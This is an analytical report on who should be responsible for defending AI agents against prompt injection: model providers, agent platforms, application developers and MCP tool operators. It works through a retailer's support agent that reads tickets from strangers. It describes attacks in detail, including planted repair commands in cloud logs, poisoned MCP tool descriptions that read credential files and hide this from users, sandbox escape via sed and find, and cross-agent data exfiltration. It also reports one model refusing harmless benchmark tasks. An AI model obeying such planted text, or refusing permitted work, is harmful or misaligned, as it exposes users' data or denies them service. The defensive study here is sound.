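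Microsoft's finished Copilot products come with a safety system, but a retailer that builds its own application has to arrange one itself. Microsoft recommends starting with the finished products because they require the least expertise and responsibility from the customer. That advice is reasonable for a retailer with no security engineers, although Microsoft has a commercial interest in giving it.

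### A control point without an owner

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility and describes five kinds of actor. Model developers have "ongoing work to do" against prompt injection. Deployers can use established controls such as isolated environments, minimal access and monitoring. Users decide how much permission to grant, and third parties such as merchants may be able to detect the limits of an agent's authority. The brief only defines the fifth kind, companies that provide tools and harnesses.

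A harness is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory and tool calls, so it is the main thing an agent platform runs. Later in the brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a "natural control point" for monitoring and enforcement because an agent's actions pass through it. The Forum also recommends limits on tools and actions that text in the model's context can't override. The brief therefore describes something very like the required barrier and a good place to put it, but doesn't ask harness providers to build it.

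The brief surveys practices, so the Forum had no particular need to assign duties, but it wants security guidance to match the layers each actor controls. On that principle, harness providers should receive a large share of the guidance on prompt injection. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* supports this, noting that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

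### Who is assigned what

Only OpenAI's guide assigns responsibility for something close to the separation requirement, which it gives to the deploying organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix assigns responsibility for a separation inside the model, which doesn't count as a check under the requirement. The other frameworks mostly assign responsibility for controls around the barrier between untrusted content and privileged actions, or for the consequences of not having that barrier.

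| Framework | Model provider | Agent platform | Application developer | Deploying organisation | The separation itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Susceptibility of the model, disclosure of weaknesses | Tool-execution controls in one place, support in others | Guardrails, data access, plugins | Data classification, limits on access, incident response | Not assigned |
| Cloud Security Alliance, matrix | Marking instructions and data | The same | The same | Boundaries for its agents | Assigned to all providers, but inside the model |
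| Cloud Security Alliance, agent model | Controls from the matrix | Controls from the matrix | Controls from the matrix | All agent actions, if it is the Agent Owner | Part of the owner's general accountability |
| OpenAI | Supplying the model's output | Security of the service, enforcement of the access it provides | No separate role | Authority, approvals and the outcome | Assigned to the deploying organisation |
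| AWS, for Bedrock | No stated duty | Security of the service, optional filters | Preventing prompt injection, as the customer | The same, if it is the customer | Not assigned separately from prevention in general |
| Microsoft | Filtering, if it runs the AI platform | Filtering inputs and outputs | Inspecting prompts and plugin exchanges | Access controls, user education | Not assigned |
| Frontier Model Forum | Continuing work on defences | No stated duty as a harness provider | Choices about the agent's design | Isolation, minimal access, monitoring | Described, but not assigned |

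## How far can a model provider keep instructions and data apart?

The Cloud Security Alliance wants providers to build the separation of instructions and data into the model. Only the company that trains a model can change how it responds to text from different sources. Since most agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, three companies could improve much of the market. Models' resistance to prompt injection has risen a good deal in the past year, but it varies widely between models and falls when attackers have had time to practise.

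### What only the provider can change

An application sends a model a list of messages, each with a role that marks it as the developer's standing instructions, the user's request or the output of a tool. The provider's software joins the messages into a single sequence and marks the boundaries with reserved tokens. The provider can also ensure that ordinary text is never converted into those tokens, so an imitation boundary typed into a support ticket remains ordinary text. This protects the boundary about as well as a parameterised query does, but the text on both sides still influences the model's output.

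Models learn what the roles mean through training. In an *instruction hierarchy*, the provider ranks the sources, typically with the developer above the user and tool results at the bottom, and trains the model on examples in which they conflict. In one example, a user might ask the model to answer support tickets, one of which contains both a complaint and a request for other customers' details. Training rewards the model for handling the complaint and ignoring the request. OpenAI generates such attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and trains its models to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks.

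The hierarchy has a gap because a role records how text arrived, not who wrote it. The stranger's ticket and the retailer's own order records both reach the support agent as tool results. Some requests in a ticket are also legitimate, such as a customer asking for a reply at a new address. The model still has to judge which requests are part of the job, and it learned to do so from examples.

Marking untrusted data can help the model distinguish it from instructions. The Frontier Model Forum describes techniques that transform untrusted text to make its origin obvious to the model. For example, software could replace every space in the ticket with an unusual character, so that a reminder appears between words throughout the text and not just at the top. A developer can do this alone and explain the convention in the standing instructions, but only the provider can train the model to give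 weight to the marks.

Finally, a provider can run classifiers, separate models that judge text as it passes through the provider's servers. Some read the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text, which a customer renting access normally cannot see. In many of its products, Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes on tool results before the model acts on them. Its auto mode adds a second classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both checks. The second classifier judges the action independently of the main model, but it is also a trained model and can be wrong.

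### Resistance in late 2026

For years, developers mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading these tests were. They tuned attacks to each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

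Providers have since published results for both kinds of test. The most detailed are in Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026. Anthropic did most of the testing with Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to measure their security. Gray Swan's fixed benchmark consists of attacks that people submitted to public competitions and that worked against several models. Its automated attacker, Shade, practises on the test scenarios.

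| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | What the attacks were tuned to | Broken at least once, without injection probes | Broken at least once, with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fable 5.1 | 15 | Other models, in competitions | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | Models in competitions | Not reported | 8.5% |
| Shade, coding | Fable 5.1 | 200 | The test scenarios | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
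| Stronger Shade, coding | Fable 5.1 | 200 | The test scenarios | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Shade, operating a computer screen | Fable 5.1 | 200 | The test scenarios | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Anthropic's browser test | Fable 5.1 | 10 | An older model, Opus 4.7 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The fixed benchmark shows real progress. OpenAI's figure fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But the score also depends on the edition of the test. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers beat Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. By September, the published results included Gray Swan's newer scenarios and attacks, and the same model's figure was 4.8%.

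The coding results are much worse. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. The probes reduced that to 12.80%, but an attacker with 200 attempts still got through at least once in nearly every scenario. Anthropic considers the test "highly permissive", because real attackers don't know the deployment they are aiming at and risk detection each time they try. This is a fair point about a retailer's private support agent, but a weaker one about a coding assistant that anyone can buy and attack at home, where nobody is watching. Gray Swan also trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so an attacker who practised on the current model might do better.

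Many of the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 were on a different model. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possibly about hacking or biological weapons, it can pass the request to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack went through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This suggests that Fable 5.1 is far more resistant, but the classifier determined which requests it answered, and those may have been easier to resist.

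OpenAI's own tests show a similar spread. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, averaged over queries, up from 96.23%. A month later it reported 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the two tests are comparable, Sol fails about fourteen times as often as Astra. Both models scored 99.99% against direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer. Roles may explain part of the gap between direct and indirect attacks, since a user's message is clearly labelled as the user's, while a stranger's text arrives inside material the model is supposed to use.

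These are already not the newest models. Anthropic released a successor in November, whose system card thezvi discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Planted commands in cloud logs

Independent tests show even larger differences between models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) examined agents that read cloud logs, where software records its errors, and then try to fix the fault. When a visitor's input causes an error, the software usually copies that input into the log, so a stranger can write to the log without an account on the system.

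Shah wrote 32 attacks and ten harmless entries. In a typical attack, an error message ends with a "resolution" that cites an invented company procedure and includes a command that grants wide powers to an account. He ran each attack five times on eight models in April 2026, in a test setup that intercepted the commands instead of executing them. In the main condition, he told the models that they could investigate and fix problems. In another, he told them to report their findings and not carry out any fixes.

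| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
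| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Several of these models were already old at the time, so the table is a poor guide to what a developer would buy today. It is better evidence that models from the same provider can differ in how well they resist injections. Of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet 4.6, Opus flagged injections in 80% of trials and Sonnet in 72%, yet only Opus ran planted commands.

But Sonnet's 0% probably understates how much the attacks influenced it. It ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless entries. Opus ran dangerous commands about as often in the trials with harmless entries as in the attack trials. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns in their text, a method he calls brittle, so these smaller differences deserve some caution.

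The same pattern appears within Anthropic's newer range. Anthropic reports that, without probes, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and 19.47% on Sonnet 5. The Sonnet 5 figure rises to 40.30% with extended thinking switched off, which makes the model reason less before acting.

Microsoft's classifier caught one of the 32 attacks in the logs, Google's caught none, and Amazon's doesn't inspect tool results. But all the classifiers Shah tried caught the same attacks once he removed the log formatting. He thinks the timestamps and error codes made the commands look like routine operations. That is plausible, because genuine repair notes also tell the reader to run commands. They differ from the attacks in who wrote them, which the text doesn't reveal.

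### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

A 1% success rate sounds tolerable until one remembers that the retailer's form is open to everyone. Let *p* be the probability that one hostile ticket succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next, then *n* tickets all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

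1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, the attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tickets is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th ticket. If the provider makes the model ten times more resistant, lowering *p* to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 9.5% for 100 tickets but is again about 63% for 1,000.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and the published figures don't fit it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks beat Opus 4.5 on the first attempt 4.7% of the time, within ten attempts 33.6% of the time and within a hundred 63% of the time. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when the formula predicts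 that success is practically certain.

The formula overestimates the attacker's success because *p* varies between scenarios, with attacks succeeding easily in some and hardly ever in others. In an extreme case, one agent in a hundred always falls for the attack and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has still beaten only one agent in a hundred. Shah saw something like this on a small scale. GPT-4o resisted one crude attack in all five trials and ran the command from a disguised one in all five. (We therefore learn less from his 160 trials per model than we would from 160 different attacks.) So when *p* varies and nothing else changes between attempts, the 63% is an upper limit.

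But attackers do change their attacks between attempts. Someone who studies each failure and rewrites the ticket raises *p* as they go, so the ceiling no longer holds. Failures can also spread across organisations that share a model. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. An attack that works can therefore hit many organisations on the same day, though a retailer whose agent happens to resist it may be safer than the formula suggests.

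### What a provider can and cannot promise

The argument for making model providers responsible is that one provider can protect many customers at once. A retailer can't retrain Claude, and neither can the developer who built its support agent. When OpenAI cuts the attack success rate on a benchmark from 27.0% to 8.5%, every customer who moves to the new model benefits without having to understand the attack. The history of cloud computing suggests this matters a lot, because customers were slow to adopt even simple protections that they had to switch on themselves.

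The main objection is that a provider sees too little of what happens around its model. A request to a hosted model normally includes the names and descriptions of the tools, so the provider may know that the agent can send email. It doesn't know whether those emails can reach only the retailer's staff or anyone in the world, or whether the customer table holds test data or home addresses. Customers download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so the provider doesn't see the requests and can't run classifiers on them. It also can't recall a weak version. Llama, the least resistant model in Shah's test, has open weights.

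This objection still applies despite Anthropic's perfect score in the browser test. Anthropic ran that test in Claude Cowork, its own agent product, where it also controlled the software that carries out tool calls. A developer who buys access to the model alone doesn't automatically get the same protection.

A provider of a bare model can still meet some duties, the first of which is to publish measured failure rates. CoSAI already holds providers responsible for documenting known weaknesses, but an admission that injections sometimes work does little to help someone decide whether an agent may send email. A useful report would give a failure rate for every model the provider offers in each common setting, along with the number of attempts, the safeguards in force and whether the attacker had practised on the test. Disclosure has been uneven. When VentureBeat compared four providers in June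 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of task, OpenAI a single score from one internal test, and Google none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since begun reporting results for repeated attempts, so at least two large providers can publish such figures.

A second duty providers could meet is to let developers label inputs by source. "Tool result" is too coarse a label when it covers both a stranger's ticket and the retailer's own records. A provider could accept more specific labels, train its models to respect them, make them impossible to forge from within the labeled text, and publish how much they help. The developer would have to supply the labels, since only the developer's software can identify which field came from the public form.

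The third is notice of changes, and Anthropic's own testing shows why customers need it. Anthropic changed the default settings of its newer models so that thinking was on unless the customer specified otherwise. As a result, Anthropic reports, Gray Swan, a specialist in testing these models, labelled some runs "without thinking" when the models had been thinking, and Anthropic had to publish corrected figures. An ordinary developer would be even less likely to notice such a change. Rerouting raises the same problem. A developer might choose Fable 5.1 for its resistance but have Opus 4.8 answer a large share of the requests, so each response should at least identify the model that produced it.

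Training and classifiers make it rarer for a stranger's ticket to lead to the email, and for some tasks very rare, but they don't guarantee that it will never happen. The measured rate applies only to the attacks that testers tried. A guarantee would require software that refuses to send the email whatever the model returns, and the provider of a bare model doesn't run that software.

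## What can an application developer enforce, and at what cost?

The company that builds the support agent can write software that refuses to send an email, whatever the model returns. It also makes most of the choices that determine how much harm a hostile ticket can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an "operator or deployer" that chooses the model and tools, sets the policies, supplies the credentials and takes on operational responsibility. That covers both the application developer and the deploying organisation, which are often the same company. Guidance usually addresses this party because it alone decided to connect the customer table and the mail service to a form that strangers fill in.

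The software that holds the credentials may belong to someone else, as Surapani and colleagues also point out, and this limits what a developer can install.

### Dropping privileges

The simplest rule for developers, which David C relays for the NCSC, is that a model reading a party's text should hold only that party's privileges. An agent reading a customer's ticket could then look up her orders and reply to her, but do little else. The developer can enforce this with ordinary code that takes the customer's identity from her login and adds it to every database query, so the model cannot retrieve anyone else's records. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) suggests much the same for a furniture retailer's chatbot, which would have no access to other customers' data throughout the session.

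The rule is harder to apply to the retailer's agent. The retailer's form accepts tickets from people who haven't logged in and who have almost no privileges, so the agent could do very little about a genuine complaint from one of them. The support worker also asks for the whole queue at once. If the model reads forty tickets in one session, the rule limits it to the powers that all forty writers share. The developer can fix that by starting a new session for each ticket. But some tasks, such as refunding everyone who reports the same fault, need both strangers' text and wide powers, and for those the developer has to divide the work between models.

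### A reader without tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that all follow a principle very close to the separation requirement. One of the simpler ways to apply that principle to the support agent is to give the ticket to a model that has no tools.

1. Ordinary code fetches one ticket and passes it to the reading model.
2. The reading model answers in a fixed form, with a category from a short list (late parcel, refund, broken item) and an order number.
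3. Ordinary code checks the answer. It rejects any category that isn't on the list and any order that doesn't belong to the customer who filed the ticket.
4. A second model, which has tools but never sees the ticket, receives the category and the order number and deals with the case.

The stranger's instructions reach only the reading model, so at worst his own ticket ends up in the wrong category. The design works less well when an honest customer writes about something the list doesn't cover, because a person then has to read the ticket.

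Sometimes the second model needs the customer's own words, for example to quote them in a reply. Willison's *dual LLM pattern*, from 2023, gives it a placeholder instead. The second model can put the placeholder in an email, and ordinary software swaps in the real text when it sends the message. The second model never reads the text, so it can't follow any instructions the text contains. However, the attacker may still influence the reading model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if the reading model drafts the reply and has seen private data, it could encode that data in the reply using invisible characters.

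### CaMeL

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich took the idea further with CaMeL, in which a model writes a program before anyone opens a ticket. For the morning's queue, the program might look like this:

```
for ticket in fetch_tickets():
    order = find_order(ticket.order_number)
    reply = reading_model("Answer this complaint", ticket, order)
    send_email(ticket.sender, reply)
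```

1. A planning model reads the worker's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program from these alone.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It keeps each ticket in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. Where the program needs a judgement about the text, it calls a reading model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A reply that draws on a ticket and an order carries the restrictions of both.
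5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy, for example that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

The hostile ticket can't add a step, because the program was complete before the interpreter fetched the ticket. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*. It doesn't protect the values that pass through the steps. The stranger could put another customer's order number in his ticket, and the program would look up that order and email him the details. The policy check in step 5 would stop the email only if the developer has labelled each order as readable by the customer who placed it. So a fixed plan doesn't meet the separation requirement without policies, and somebody who understands the retailer's data has to write them.

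### The price in unfinished tasks

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, with 35 goals for an attacker. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports CaMeL's original result as 77% of tasks solved, compared with 84% without a defence.

Newer results vary much more. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents and ran CaMeL in every agent without configuring any policies.

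| Model | Tasks solved, no defence | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to handle the restrictions better, but the trend is loose. On their other benchmark, on industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's score fell about five points and Fable 5's fell about 21.

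Most of the tasks lost with CaMeL failed because its planning model had to write the program before it saw any data. If a customer writes that her parcel arrived but the lamp inside was broken, an ordinary agent would ask for a photograph, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already contains a branch for broken goods.

The GPT-5.5 row would discourage most developers from using CaMeL. No attack succeeded even without a defence, so on this test CaMeL lowered performance by 13 points with no security benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones, and attackers who practise succeed much more often than tests with a fixed list of attacks suggest.

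The table also leaves out how policies affect task success. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on the banking tasks. In a separate comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own, less restrictive design solved 59 but let a few attacks through.

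Agents that work by looking at a screen lose even more, because almost any step may depend on what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. The programs averaged 213 lines, against 52 for AgentDojo tasks, with branches for events such as a cookie banner covering the page. Attackers can exploit those branches, for example by putting a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement so that the program clicks on the banner, which the plan allows.

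Some defences disrupt ordinary tasks less. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into checks on each tool call. In its test, no injection achieved the attacker's aim, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points. With 48 runs per condition, that is a difference of four runs. Repeating the user's request to the model barely reduced ordinary task completion, but 31.9% of attacks still succeeded, down from 46.5%.

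*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that developers can also reduce these drawbacks by confining sensitive tools to particular agents. The retailer, for example, might let only one of several agents send email. However, all the AgentDojo figures may overstate how well the defences work. When *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several of them on less predictable tasks, agents using them completed far fewer.

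### What the developer needs from others

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that CaMeL replaces the agent's tool-calling loop with its own planner and interpreter. A developer who runs the loop can make that change, but one who uses a hosted loop needs the agent platform to support it. Without that support, the developer can't keep the ticket from the model that chooses the tools, insert an interpreter, or track values that exist only on the platform's servers.

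When the developer rents the agent, the design with a reader that has no tools works much better. The developer can fetch and sort the tickets in its own code, then pass only the category and order number to the hosted agent, which never gets access to the ticketing service. The developer can also restrict the tools it writes. If the platform accepts a different credential for each session, the developer can limit the lookup tool to one customer's orders. But a tool call doesn't show whether the model read a stranger's text first, so any such limit has to apply to every call, including harmless ones.

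CaMeL also relies on tool descriptions. The planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the description must specify the output's format. The descriptions in both of Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmarks didn't, so the researchers had to add the formats. They consider this a modest, one-time job, which is fair for a fixed set of tools but less so for outside services that change without notice. The planning model also treats the descriptions as trustworthy, so any instruction a tool operator hides in one reaches it directly.

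Provenance labels are harder for a developer to supply. A shop's web page may show the shop's own price beside a stranger's review, both at the same address. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for browser agents in which website operators mark each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and say who may read it. The software hides untrusted and private parts behind placeholders and asks the user before any action that would break its rules.

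On a set of 28 mock websites, SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of tasks, depending on the model, and blocked every attack, even though the attacker could dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. For two of the five models, SPIDES completed more tasks than the undefended agent, partly because hiding passwords and phishing messages from the main model avoided some refusals. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, from a simulated user who never approved an unsafe request. But the researchers controlled the mock websites and could label them all. A developer who wanted this protection on the real web would need thousands of shops to label their own pages.

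A developer also depends on other companies' agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first agent fetched the records and the second had a reading model summarise them, and both handled the planted instruction as data. The second agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

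Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels stopped every attack in the researchers' benchmark. Both agents have to support the channels, so a developer whose agent passes work to another company's agent can't adopt this defense alone.

### Can developers do this work?

David C has noticed that many people experienced in web security misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection. Evidence about what developers build is limited, but *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) describes in detail the attacks their team carried out in 2025, with permission, on two commercial agent products.

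One was an assistant that proposed fixes for bugs reported on GitHub. A stranger could file a bug report, and the assistant would work on it once the project's owner had tagged it. Its developers let it run only approved commands, which they chose from those that agents often used in benchmark tests. They left out obviously dangerous commands but kept *sed* and *find*, which can each start other programs. The testers used these to take control of the machine running the assistant, where they could reach copies of other customers' code.

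When the testers asked about safeguards, the developers replied that a user who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers had hidden instructions in a link with no visible text, so the owner saw an ordinary bug report while the assistant also read the instructions.

The other product was a hosted service for building chatbots. It placed few restrictions on what the chatbots could run, because its developers assumed customers would add their own safeguards before deploying a chatbot. Code ran on the service's machines with unrestricted internet access, and data from earlier sessions remained there. Customers could hardly have fixed either problem, since the machines weren't theirs.

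Two products are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and the second case involved a malicious customer rather than a hostile document. But both products came from companies with formal security reviews. A solo developer would have no such review and would probably be less likely to notice what *sed* can do.

Specialists also get this wrong. Garby and colleagues found ways to leak data through CaMeL's tracking. In one, a program starts by marking a customer as rich and changes the mark if her balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so the interpreter never records that the mark depends on private data. The program can then send an email that reveals whether her balance is high. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) listed further work, including formal proofs, needed to turn the prototype into a product. Garby and colleagues have since built an agent on an interpreter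 with machine-checked proofs, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks.

### The case for binding developers

The main argument for making application developers responsible is that they know what their agent does and what it can access. Sending email is routine for an agent that writes newsletters but dangerous for one that can read a customer table, and the mail service receives the same request from both. Developers can also make the easiest fix, which is to leave a tool out.

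When a developer installs a barrier, its agent can no longer complete some tasks, and customers notice those failures sooner than they notice the attacks the barrier prevents. If the barrier is voluntary, a competitor can leave it out and sell an agent that appears to work better. Requiring every developer to install one would remove that advantage.

The main objection is that thousands of small builders would each have to solve a specialist problem. Much the same arrangement failed for SQL injection, which was far simpler to fix. If researchers at Google and ETH Zurich left gaps in their interpreter, a two-person company is unlikely to write a sound one. Eykholt and colleagues argue that most developers now lack the expertise to protect agents, and leave the job to vaguely prompted models or to users who can't judge the risks. They want researchers to provide "plug-and-play" controls, such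 as hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call.

Defenders of the obligation can reply that no ready-made control has a way to identify which actions are privileged. A general-purpose interpreter can't determine that an order belongs to the customer who placed it, or that a refund above a certain amount needs a manager's approval. This is a good reason to make developers state those rules, but not to make each of them build the software that enforces the rules. NOMOS already divides the work roughly this way, with the organisation writing the policy and the software turning it into checks.

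People can make mistakes even when writing the rules. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant whose permissions can be set for the whole system, an agent, a session or a single tool. They found the order of precedence so complicated that users could easily weaken a protection by accident. An automated audit might miss the mistake because the policy would be valid, just not what the user meant. The support agent's developer would need a much shorter form, perhaps one that covers only whose records the agent may open for each ticket and where it may send them.

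## What can a tool protocol and the operators of tools be asked to do?

To restrict the support agent after it reads a stranger's text, a developer needs to know which text a stranger wrote. The company that runs the ticketing service can tell, because it also runs the public form. The company that runs the mail service could refuse to send the stolen records, but it receives only a valid request from an account it recognises. Many agents reach both services through MCP, and for them, information about who wrote the text can pass from the ticketing service to the mail service only if MCP's messages can carry it.

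### Where untrusted text enters a tool call

MCP connects an agent to its tools through three pieces of software. The *host* is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A *server* offers tools, and the retailer's agent would use separate servers for ticketing, the database and mail. A *client* is a connector inside the host that exchanges messages with a server, so whoever builds the host is generally responsible for the client too.

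Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tool calls, sets out the exchange. For the support agent it goes like this:

1. The client asks each server which tools it offers. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments the tool takes.
2. The host gives these descriptions to the model along with the worker's request.
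3. The model chooses a tool, such as the one that fetches tickets, and writes the arguments.
4. The client sends the call to the ticketing server.
5. The server returns the tickets, and the host adds them to the model's sequence.

Outsiders' text reaches the model at step 2, before the hostile ticket arrives at step 5, because each server's operator writes its own descriptions. Researchers call hidden instructions in a description *tool poisoning*. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read credential files first, pass their contents in an extra argument called "sidenote", and avoid mentioning this to the user.

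Text from one server can also influence calls to another. Suppose a retailer connects its agent to a free translation server run by a stranger. That server can't access customer records or send email, but the model reads its description in the same sequence as the descriptions of tools that can do both. One malicious tool claimed priority over every other server's tools, so a model that accepted the claim would report each planned call, and the user request behind it, to the attacker's log.

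The mail server cannot detect this from the call alone, and since July 2026 MCP has had no sessions to link a call to earlier ones on the same server. Only the host has the descriptions, the tickets and the proposed email together. On the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a maintainer and engineers from GitHub and AWS call risk "a property of the session, not of any single server", because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

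### What the specification requires

In the specification, MUST in capitals marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD in capitals marks advice that a builder may ignore for a good reason. The same words have no special force in lower case.

| Party | Duty | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | MUST |
| Clients | Distrust a server's labels on its own tools unless the server is trusted | MUST |
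| Clients | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show arguments before a call, validate results before the model reads them, keep logs | SHOULD |
| Applications | Keep a person in the loop who can refuse a tool call, and show which tools the model can use | SHOULD |
| Hosts | Get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool or exposing user data to a server | "must", in lower case |

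The duty to get consent before every tool call would help the retailer most, but it is the one written in lower case. It comes from the Model Context Protocol overview drafted for the July 2026 release, and the previous version had the same wording. The overview adds that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is true because MCP is a message format, and a host that skips the consent step sends the same call as a host that doesn't. The mail server therefore can't tell whether the worker approved the email.

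The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs but doesn't define what that involves. It is hard to see what a ticketing server should do, since deleting everything that reads like a request would also delete honest customers' requests.

### Seven clients and four poisoned tools

The MCP specification doesn't require hosts to check tool descriptions for hidden instructions. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues at the New York Institute of Technology tested seven widely used applications to see which did so anyway, and they published the results in March 2026. They call the applications "clients", but MCP's term is "hosts".

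The researchers ran a malicious server on their own machines, connected each application to it and typed a harmless request, such as adding 12 and 12. The poisoned tools tried to read credential files, log the user's other tool calls, create a link that hid its true destination, and download and run a script. In a separate test of *static validation*, an automatic check of a tool's description when the user adds it, the researchers registered tools with obviously hostile descriptions and watched for a rejection or a warning.

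| Application | Static validation | Attacks stopped | Partly successful | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cursor | None | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cline | Partial | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue | None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Langflow | None | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Five of the seven applications had no static validation, but four of those five still stopped at least one attack. Claude Desktop accepted every description and stopped three attacks. Huang and colleagues attribute many of these results to refusals by the model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most of the applications. Under the separation requirement, such refusals don't count as a check because they depend on the model's own judgement.

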